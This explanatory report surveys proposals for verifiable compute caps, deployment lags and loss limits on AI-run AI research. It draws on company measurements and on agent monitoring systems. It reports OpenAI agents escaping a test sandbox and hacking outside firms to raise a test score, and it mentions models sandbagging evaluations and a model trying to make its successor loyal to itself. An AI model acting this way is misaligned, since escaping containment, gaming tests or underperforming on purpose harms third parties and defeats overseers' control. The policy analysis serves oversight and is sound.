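# Verifiable limits on the compute AI companies use to automate AI research

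## AI-run AI research and the case for limiting it

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. The leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already use their own models for much of this work. Since mid-2026, some of their employees and executives, along with outside researchers and a few legislators, have argued for slowing this automation. One proposal is to cap the computing power a company may use for it. Rivals and governments would have little reason to trust that a company was complying unless someone outside it could check, so the proposals usually include a verification plan.

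### How companies build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Most are large language models, which read and write text in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one. Work on a new model begins with ideas for improving it, such as a different mix of data or a change to the training procedure. Engineers write code to test each idea in a small experiment and keep the changes that work. These changes go into a large training run, in which the model processes vast amounts of text while an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Engineers then train the model further on worked examples and automatically scored tasks. The last step is evaluation, which tests what the model can do and how it behaves. In practice, the steps overlap and repeat.

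*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, divides the work of AI research between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and decide which ideas get computing time. Engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, fix bugs, look for efficiency gains and assemble datasets. When the workshop met in July 2025, AI helped mainly with the engineering.

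By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without measuring their value. Much of the code comes from agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, running programs and correcting their own mistakes, while a person checks on them occasionally.

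Agents are also good at running experiments towards a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and had a separate copy of Claude judge whether the researcher or a model had proposed the better next step. It preferred Mythos Preview's proposal 64% of the time. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

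In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Leading means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. The share had been under 1% in February, and no measured part of the work was fully autonomous, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). Claude also did the grading, so the figure is partly a model's assessment of its own role.

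METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI assistance speeds up the company's work. According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The doubling is uncertain, since the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from other companies. Readers cannot recalculate the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

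### Compute and where it goes

Compute is the computing work that AI chips do, measured in chip-hours or in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At full speed, 100,000 of them would take about twelve days to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Real runs take longer because they never reach full speed.

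Training uses compute to make or change a model. Inference uses it to run an existing model, for customers or for the company's own staff. Some kinds of training include inference, because the model first generates many attempts at a problem and the algorithm then adjusts the weights according to which attempts succeeded.

A company's chips have several competing uses. The example below shows how an invented company divides its chips among these uses, to make the later comparison of caps concrete.

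| Use | What the chips do | Share in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Produce the next model in large runs | 25% |
| Experiments | Test ideas in smaller runs | 25% |
| Internal inference | Run the company's own coding and research agents | 10% |
| External inference | Serve customers | 32% |
| Safety work | Study and test models for dangerous behaviour | 4% |
| Idle | Wait between jobs or for repair | 4% |

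In practice, the same chip-hour can count as both "safety" and "training", because safety is a purpose and safety researchers also train models, run experiments and use agents. Anthropic counts safety work as part of its AI R&D compute. For one week in July 2026, it estimated that safety work made up about 6% of that compute and AI-driven research and development about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

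### The argument for a limit

The case for limiting AI-run AI research rests on a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which then speed it up further. I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, wrote in 1964 that a smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion". Recursive self-improvement is the current term for the extreme form of this loop, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people.

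A simple calculation shows why people worry about AI speeding up AI research. Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months to build and each generation doubles the speed of research. The next generation takes six months, the one after that takes three, and the whole series fits within two years. Now suppose each generation also needs twice as much research as the last. The two effects cancel, and a new generation arrives every twelve months. Much of the disagreement over AI R&D automation is about which of these cases is closer to reality.

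The argument for a cap depends on the claim that human oversight won't keep up with faster research, and Toner and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. First, as AI does more of the research, people see and understand less of it, because fewer results are in a form they can follow and they have less time to review them. A model with aims its makers did not intend might then use the research process to further those aims. Second, faster progress leaves everyone from company executives to legislators less time to notice a dangerous new ability and respond. Competition makes both problems worse, since a company that stops to check its agents' work falls behind competitors that don't.

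In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives two reasons he came to support slowing down AI development. The first is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build AI. The second is an incident at OpenAI that July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents broke out of a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a group of more capable agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

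Pacing here means deliberately slowing the rate at which more capable models appear, rather than halting training. Amodei thinks there was no good way to use the extra time in 2023, when models were too weak to show the failures that matter. Today's models do show them, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

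Compute is an attractive target for limits because automated research runs on it, whereas nobody can ration ideas, and human effort matters less as agents take over the work. Anthropic expects that under full recursive self-improvement, the pace of progress would depend entirely on the supply of compute and on discoveries that make better use of it. Such discoveries would weaken a cap on compute, since a company that finds a more efficient method can do more research with the same allowance.

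A company that slows down alone mostly gives up its place to a less cautious rival. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and each could verify that the others had. It also acknowledges that verification would be hard, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and the chips have many legitimate uses, and that a developer that secretly continued could take the lead.

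### The doubt about bottlenecks

The loop may stall for other reasons. Under Amdahl's law, the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the time the other parts take. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI cuts that to nothing, the project goes only twice as fast. At Anthropic, human review of code already became a bottleneck once agents were producing so much of it. Other bottlenecks could be research taste, the supply of chips and electricity, or the need for some new idea that agents are bad at finding.

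Participants in the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe split roughly into those who expected rapid, compounding progress and those who expected an early plateau. More data may not settle the disagreement, because those who expect rapid progress can treat any obstacle as a temporary fault in the tools, while those who expect a plateau can treat any success as one more task that happened to be easy to automate. The evidence from Anthropic somewhat supports the expectation of rapid progress in the near term, since METR, in Lorica's summary, found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

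This doubt affects how well a cap would work. If compute is what limits research, a cap should slow research immediately. If human judgement is the scarce input, a company may have chips to spare, and a mild cap would neither burden it much nor slow it much. Researchers have tried to quantify this with growth models.

### One run, all research, or the AI researchers

People use "compute cap" for at least three different limits, and the invented company shows how far apart they are.

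A cap on a single training run limits the operations that go into one model. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025) explains. Developers may exceed that threshold, but doing so brings reporting and safety duties. If the threshold were a cap, it would stop the company from building one very large model but leave it free to spend the same 60% of its chips on smaller runs, experiments and agents. The cap would also become less effective as methods improved. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think that a new model trained with under 10^25 operations can probably already beat larger models that are several months older.

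A cap on all R&D compute covers training, experiments and research agents. Under a 40% cap, the invented company would have to move a third of its research chips to customers or safety work, or switch them off. It could choose what to cut, and might well keep every agent and shrink its training runs. This kind of cap slows research whether people or AI direct it.

A cap on the compute that runs AI researchers applies only to internal inference for research. Set at 5%, it would halve the hypothetical company's agents, but the company could use the freed chips for a larger training run. Of the three caps, this one targets the feedback loop most directly, and it leaves most research compute unrestricted. EconoTimes, describing Anthropic's July figures, reported that AI-driven work took about an eighth of R&D compute. This cap is also the hardest of the three to police, because the same model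 on the same chips may design a training experiment and later repair the billing software.

Proposals often pair these caps with a deployment lag, a set period after training during which a company can't use a new model for internal AI research. The lag restricts which models can do the research but doesn't limit how much compute it uses.

### From the July letter to the December bill

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-out, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). They wanted the means to slow down if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,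 and Meta*, 2026), so people who disagreed about whether the time had come could all sign. Willison (2026) counts 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) divides the letter into three claims, each of which could be wrong independently of the others: companies are close to fully automating AI R&D, doing so would carry serious risks, and building the option to pace is a good response.

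Amodei's September essay went further and called for a slowdown. It proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then common standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to having such evaluators. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed legal "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. On December 7, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. The bill would cap the compute that large developers use to build more capable systems and require them to report monthly how they divide their compute, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

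## Design proposals: what quantity a cap would limit

SB 27, as Lifland and colleagues describe it, combines two limits: a maximum share of compute for frontier R&D, and a deployment lag. Close relatives of both appeared in August 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, and its staff wrote the proposals in about a week in response to the employees' letter. They gave the US government four options:

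1. **A temporary pause.** Companies stop improving their frontier models, including those they use only internally. A regulator could enforce this by requiring them to spend 100% of their compute on external inference, so that any chips without customers would sit idle.
2. **Minimum shares.** Companies spend at least 70% of their compute, for example, on serving customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. Officials adjust the shares as they measure how capable the models are becoming.
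3. **Limits on which models may do AI research.** Companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, or only models below a set level of capability.
4. **A ceiling on risk.** Outside assessors with employee-level access estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, and the company must stay below a limit such as 1% a month.

The staff suggest working through the list in order, but choosing either the minimum shares or the limits on research models. Even under the pause, a company could stockpile data for later training, and its engineers could keep making inference more efficient.

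Other writers have since proposed limiting different quantities. The table compares the main designs and two simple variants, a fixed cap and a token quota.

| Design | What it limits | What it leaves free | What an inspector must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum share | Capabilities R&D as a percentage of all compute | The mix of training, experiments and agents within the share | Every chip, and the purpose of every large job |
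| Minimum shares | Whatever remains after customers and safety research | The mix within that remainder | Who the customers are, and what the safety teams publish |
| Absolute cap | Chip-hours of capabilities R&D | Any amount of other computing | Every research job, and evidence that none is missing |
| Token quota per researcher | AI labour per employee | Experiments, training runs and hiring | Token logs and staff lists |
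| Deployment lag | How new the research agents are | The number of agents, experiments and training runs | When each model finished training, and what the agents work on |
| Capability ceiling | How capable the research agents are | Training and selling stronger models | Test results, and what the agents work on |
| Loss limit | How well a new model predicts text | Later training, experiments and agents | Scores on a shared text, and how the company trained the model |

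### A share of compute, or a fixed amount

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping capabilities R&D at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The hypothetical company from the earlier example uses 60% of its compute for training, experiments and research agents, so it would have to cut that share by three quarters. It could still keep all its agents, which use 10%, and limit training and experiments to the remaining 5%. The cap would slow the company's research, but agents would do a larger share of the research that remained.

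Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training, and the internal inference that supports these. They also track customer traffic that the company later trains on, since it contributes to capabilities. They concede that the boundary is hard to define precisely, but think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't get large capability gains from compute it has labelled as something else.

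To check a percentage cap, an inspector needs to know the company's total compute use as well as the part the cap limits. Larsen and Dean therefore pair the cap with verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), in which the company regularly reports how it used its compute and an independent auditor checks the report. The company would log each job's user, chip type and running time, convert usage on different chips to a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, and sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else.

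A cap set as a share of compute also lets a company do more research as it grows. If a company under a 15% cap doubles its chips, its research allowance doubles too, and the hypothetical company could return to its old amount of research by growing fourfold. An absolute cap, such as a fixed number of H100-equivalent hours per month, would prevent this, but it would be more sensitive to errors in converting chips. If the auditor overstates every chip's output by 10%, the measured share of compute used for research stays correct, but the measured total is 10% too high.

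Choosing the amount is the harder problem with a fixed cap. A cap that constrains the largest company may leave a smaller rival free to catch up, and better methods let everyone do more research with the same chip-hours. The Substack writer felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, favours limits that officials can adjust, such as a cap that rises at a set rate, over a complete pause. Nobody knows when the most dangerous period will come, and a pause that starts too early uses up time when safety work is less productive. A rising cap handles that uncertainty better than a fixed one, although someone still has to choose the rate.

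Setting minimum shares for other uses of compute would also limit capabilities R&D. If 70% of compute must serve customers and 25% must go to published safety research, at most 5% is left for capabilities R&D. This is a very tight cap that also dictates how the other compute is used. The invented company would have to more than double its external inference, from 32% to 70%, and if it couldn't find enough customers, it would have to switch off research chips. Its 4% of idle compute would also use up most of the 5%, unless the rule left idle chips out of the total.

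Serving a customer leaves evidence outside the company, which helps an inspector. But a friendly customer could use the company's model to generate training data and send it back, so inference counted as external would serve the company's research. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data. It thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough for enforcement if the penalties were harsh enough, but it would prefer auditors with access like that of a privileged employee.

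For the safety share, the proposal relies on publication, so that an auditor doesn't have to decide whether each project is really safety research. The share would start at about 5% of compute, low enough to tolerate even if all of it advanced capabilities, and rise towards 25% if the arrangement worked. The proposal's own modelling assumes that the safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. That would double the company's effective research allowance.

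A minimum for safety compute might not slow capability research by itself, because a company could take the compute from its customers instead. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models that choice. New capabilities arrive later only if the compute comes from capability research, and that delay gives safety researchers more time but also makes customers wait longer for better models. In the paper's baseline, moving customer compute to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Also cutting capability research lowers it by at most one more percentage point.

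This somewhat weakens the case for a cap, but the model's assumptions limit how much. Gan has to assume how effectively safety research turns compute into lower risk. The regulator in the model also faces a deadline for every capability, so it can't choose a long slowdown.

### Rationing AI work per researcher

A token quota would limit how much AI labour each researcher could use. No published proposal for one appears to exist as of December 2026, but the idea is worth considering because it addresses a problem that the compute caps miss. Part of the case for slowing down is that people understand less of the research as agents do more of it. A company under a 15% compute cap could still have a few people nominally supervising a huge number of agents, whereas a quota would tie the amount of agent work to the number of people available to check it.

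A per-researcher quota grows with headcount, which a company could inflate. If each researcher may use ten million tokens a day, a company with 1,000 researchers gets ten billion, and hiring 500 more raises that to fifteen billion. The quota works as intended if the new staff supervise agents, but not if the company merely gives research titles to its salespeople or signs up contractors to get more tokens. An inspector would therefore have to check what people do as well as what the machines do.

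Tokens are also an uneven measure of work, because a token from a large model takes more compute to produce than one from a small model and may accomplish far more. A token quota would push companies towards models that get more done per token, which might use more compute for each one.

The quota doesn't restrict experiments either. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

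(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes people and agents, and compute means the compute used for their experiments. If a quota halved total labour, progress would fall to 0.5^0.55, or about 68% of its earlier rate. Doubling the compute for experiments would then bring the rate back to about 93%, but chips freed from the agents would supply only part of the extra compute. In the invented company, halving the agents frees 5% of all compute, which raises the experiments' share from 25% to 30% and brings progress back to about 74%. The company would have to take the rest from customers or its large training runs, or buy more chips.

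Tadepalli also argues that growth in R&D compute caused much of the acceleration at Anthropic. After accounting for that growth, he estimates that AI assistance caused less than half of the acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%, and concludes that the evidence favours restricting R&D compute. If he is right, a token quota would not limit the larger cause, though it might still work well as a supplement to a compute cap, to keep people involved. A single token limit for the whole company would remove the incentive to inflate the staff list, but also the link to human supervision.

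### Keeping new models out of research

The AI Futures Project suggests a deployment lag of nine months. In November, Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days.

The effect of a lag depends on how fast models are improving. A nine-month lag keeps the research agents nine points behind the newest model on some capability index if models gain one point a month, and 45 points behind if they gain five. The AI Futures Project thinks this could win over people who doubt that AI research will speed up dramatically, because if they are right, the lag would hold companies back very little. A lag also postpones when a model becomes capable enough to sabotage research or to make the next model share its aims. The public would probably get each model before the company's researchers could use it, which would give everyone else more time to adapt.

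A short waiting period may not slow research much. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei describes the waiting period as a "control rod" for the automation loop, like the rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

A company also trains continuously and saves many versions of a model, so a rule has to specify when the waiting period starts. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes that the company send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. The company could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed period, initially 10 days and possibly rising to 90. It could keep training the model during the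 wait, because blocking training as well would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could end the wait early for one named version, for example to counter a harmful model already causing damage.

An auditor can use the hash to confirm the model's date and identity, but not what the model does afterwards. To enforce a lag, an auditor also has to look at what agents are working on and decide whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with some trial and error. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies found ways to exploit them.

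A capability ceiling is similar, but the limit stays fixed as models improve. Researchers could keep using any model below the ceiling while the company trained and sold stronger ones. A ceiling could be stricter than a lag, because models above it would never become available for research, however long the company waited. It is also harder to run, because it requires a good test of capability, while a lag needs only a date. A company could train a model to do badly on tests of AI research, a practice known as sandbagging. The AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this by training the model further on research tasks to see whether hidden ability emerges, and by having automated auditors search the company's work for signs of deliberate underperformance.

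Inspectors would have to count chips under either design. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that a company could evade almost any restriction on research by breaking it on compute that nobody is effectively monitoring. An auditor might read the log of every known agent and find only old models, while the newest model worked on unrecorded chips. This seems right, and it weakens the hope that a lag would be less intrusive than a compute cap.

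### Caps compared with lags

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean tentatively judge a percentage cap to be about as good as a lag or capability ceiling, or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would combine a cap with a lag, because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has longer-term and structural benefits. If one were much easier to pass, they would push for that one.

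The August modelling by the AI Futures Project helps explain the appeal of combining them. Compared with minimum shares, the nine-month lag allowed faster progress at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. A constant share adds most of its extra time early, but the group would rather have that time late, when a mistake is more dangerous and more capable models could help with safety research.

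Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, prefers blocking internal deployment to moving compute. According to Lifland and Dean, he is mostly thinking of a system in which someone assesses each model's risk, whereas they compare the two limits as stand-alone rules. This difference explains part of the disagreement. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. Cutting research compute would leave the model doing research on fewer chips, while blocking its deployment would remove it from the research. The AI Futures Project similarly says that the best response to such a discovery is to withdraw the model until the company has good safeguards.

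Blocking deployment works best when assessors can tell which models are dangerous. Methods for detecting bad intentions are still imperfect, so it is a considerable advantage that a compute cap slows research even when assessors can't make that judgment.

Both limits also create an overhang, which is progress that builds up during a limit and arrives quickly once it ends. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that a company could move its chips straight back to research when a compute cap ends. After a lag ends, it would have stronger models ready to start research the same day. Larsen et al. don't think this makes a temporary limit useless, since the time gained may be worth more than the faster progress later, and officials could lift the limit gradually.

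### Limiting pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a limit on the models themselves. Pretraining is the first, large training run, in which a model learns to predict text token by token. Loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −log *p*, and engineers average this over text the model hasn't seen. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

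*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of what looks like clever engineering in modern AI harnesses the intelligence that comes from this stage. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits for loss and other measurements, and not to go below them until they can understand and monitor models well enough. One milestone he mentions is a successor to monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects new transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be.

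More efficient methods weaken a compute cap, but a loss limit still applies to the models they produce. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one reader who prefers perplexity to compute for roughly this reason, since more efficient use of compute seems to drive much of the recent acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates from OpenAI's own figures that its models' log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

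Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing a loss curve for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, sets out:

- **It misses reinforcement learning**, the later training on automatically scored tasks. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, yet scored 137 against o3's 149.
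- **Companies can shift the number** by changing how they set up training or format the test.
- **It could make development riskier.** Companies that reached the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make models more capable.

The comparison between GPT-4.5 and o3 is the strongest evidence against a cap on loss, because a cap set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

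Larsen and colleagues worry about the same gap. They find it plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. As an example of gaming, they describe a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Any auditor would notice that trick, but someone would have to read the training data and algorithms to catch subtler versions. Unless the agreement also restricted research on better methods, companies would keep discovering improvements that they couldn't yet use. Rivals could steal these, or the companies could apply them all at once when the limit ended.

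Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic would appear closer to a shared limit than it is. Measuring loss per character would fix that distortion, and Larsen and colleagues think a competent third party could easily prepare a common test text.

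They conclude that a loss limit would be worth having, though they prefer other forms of pacing. Kaplan would track several measures together. Combined with a compute cap, a loss limit could at least catch a company that was getting much better models out of its permitted compute.

### Waiting until a threshold is crossed

Any of these limits could start on a fixed date or be triggered by an event. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that published the report by Fist and colleagues on the July letter, favours a trigger. Officials would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and, after careful analysis, set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, or making further automation safer. AI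 might still improve much faster than it does today.

Part of the appeal of a limit with a trigger is political. People who expect automated research to plateau can agree to a threshold they think nobody will reach, and people who expect an explosion get a limit before it goes far. A trigger also suits IFP's aims better than a 15% cap starting in January, because IFP wants to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, putting cautious companies at a disadvantage, or building a regulator that a government could misuse.

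The weakness is that if capabilities grow exponentially, officials may have little time between the first clear warning and the point at which a limit is needed. IFP doesn't say how long they would have. It found the evidence of a general acceleration mixed, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, saw none in its benchmarks as of August 2026. OpenAI's loss figures have since strengthened the case that progress has sped up. Larsen and colleagues think the conditions for slowing down are already met, because companies can't yet align, control or secure their models well enough.

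The AI Futures Project's ceiling on risk is also conditional, but it would apply continuously. In its worked example, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed, and believe regulation could reduce it to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies, the 40% risk averages about 1% per company per month. The group acknowledges that this is an enormous risk to permit. By comparison, US aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion per flight-hour.

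Of all the designs, a risk ceiling comes closest to limiting what people fear. Unlike a compute cap, it would let a company continue further if it adopted a safer but less efficient method. But the risk estimate depends on judgement, so companies would press assessors to lower it, and a hostile government could use it against a company it disliked. The AI Futures Project ranks the risk ceiling best in principle but lists it last because it is the hardest to run well.

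Either kind of trigger needs measurements from before the threshold is crossed, and AI companies now hold most of that data. IFP's first recommendation is that the companies publish what they know about how far they have automated their own research.

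## Company data: measuring compute per researcher and per company

Anthropic and OpenAI both published some of this data in September 2026. Most of it covers only research work or research compute. Enforcing a percentage cap also requires knowing how research compute compares with the compute the company uses for everything else.

### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic measured how much of its AI R&D Claude performs, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic says it included compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

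IT之家 describes how Anthropic measured the share of work that Claude leads. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and listed about 15,000 model development tasks. It sorted these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI they used. A separate copy of Claude then graded the task on a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, where AI leads, and more than 90% was at AL3 (collaboration) or higher.

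These grades can't be converted into compute. An agent that leads a task gets the same grade whether it uses one chip for a minute or thousands of chips for a week.

One Anthropic monitoring system checks each action before an agent carries it out. By the company's count, it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about one in 47,000. Other monitors read transcripts afterwards and flag about 100,000 a week, of which roughly 50 go to a person. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most-used internal platform alone, according to a Korean summary by 박정환 (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*. The monitors covered all agent actions that Anthropic measured. This is encouraging for a cap, because a system that already checks every action could probably also record which project the agent was working on.

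Anthropic's compute figures cover a single week, July 13 to 20. Safety research took 6% of the compute that went to AI R&D and, as 박정환 lists it, 12% of the compute within AI-led R&D. EconoTimes incorrectly reported the 12% as the share of R&D compute used by AI-driven work. The two percentages aren't enough to calculate how much compute the AI-led work used, which is what a cap on AI researchers would limit.

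Anthropic's two figures put an upper bound on the share of R&D compute that went to AI-led work. If that share was *x*, the safety part of AI-led work took 0.12*x* of all R&D compute, which can't be larger than the 6% that went to safety research in total. So *x* was at most about 50%, if Anthropic used the same definitions for both figures. The true share could be far above or below the eighth that EconoTimes' reading implies.

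### The limits of self-reported figures

A single week may not be representative. If safety research uses 6 of every 100 chip-hours in R&D and a large training run then adds another 50, the safety share falls from 6% to 4%, although the safety teams are doing the same work as before. A company that chooses which week to report can pick one when its safety share is unusually high.

The share of compute a company uses for safety research is also a poor measure of its effort. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs much less compute than frontier training, so a company could employ many safety researchers and still report a small percentage.

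Outsiders would need different evidence to check each figure. 박정환 suggests these:

- **For the automation grades**, a method that all companies share, and a judge from outside the company or at least a model from a different developer.
- **For oversight**, the monitors' detection rate on known misbehaviour, and independent attempts to get past them. A block rate of 0.002% could mean that agents rarely try anything dangerous or that the monitor often misses it.
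- **For compute**, the definition of each category, and a chance to rerun the company's classifier on a random sample of jobs.

Staff surveys are weaker evidence than any of these. METR (2026) reviewed the AI R&D section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that its survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the sample size, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. It had also found in earlier research that people give poorly calibrated answers to surveys of this kind.

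Outside access solves only part of the problem. In METR's later assessment of Anthropic, the company said its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up its rivals. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Compute shares should be easier to publish, since a percentage helps a competitor much less than a description of a training method.

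### OpenAI's figures per researcher

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to measuring compute per person. It ranks the research organisation's staff by their use of coding agents and values that use at API prices, the prices outside developers pay to run OpenAI's models. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

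This distribution is very uneven, which an average alone would hide. Those two figures imply an average of at least $940 a day, well above the median. A uniform quota set at the median would restrict half of the staff, while one set at $7,000 would restrict only one in ten.

Reported use per researcher also depends on who counts as a researcher. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. If half of the organisation hardly used agents and OpenAI stopped counting them, its reported use per researcher would almost double without any change in the work. The figures also omit some agent use because the tools change quickly.

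OpenAI also measured agents' running time. For each eight-hour workday of human labour, its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, or about 25 hours, which is roughly one agent running around the clock for each person at work. Before June, total agent time was below total human time. Running time doesn't convert directly into compute, because a large model uses more chips per hour than a small one.

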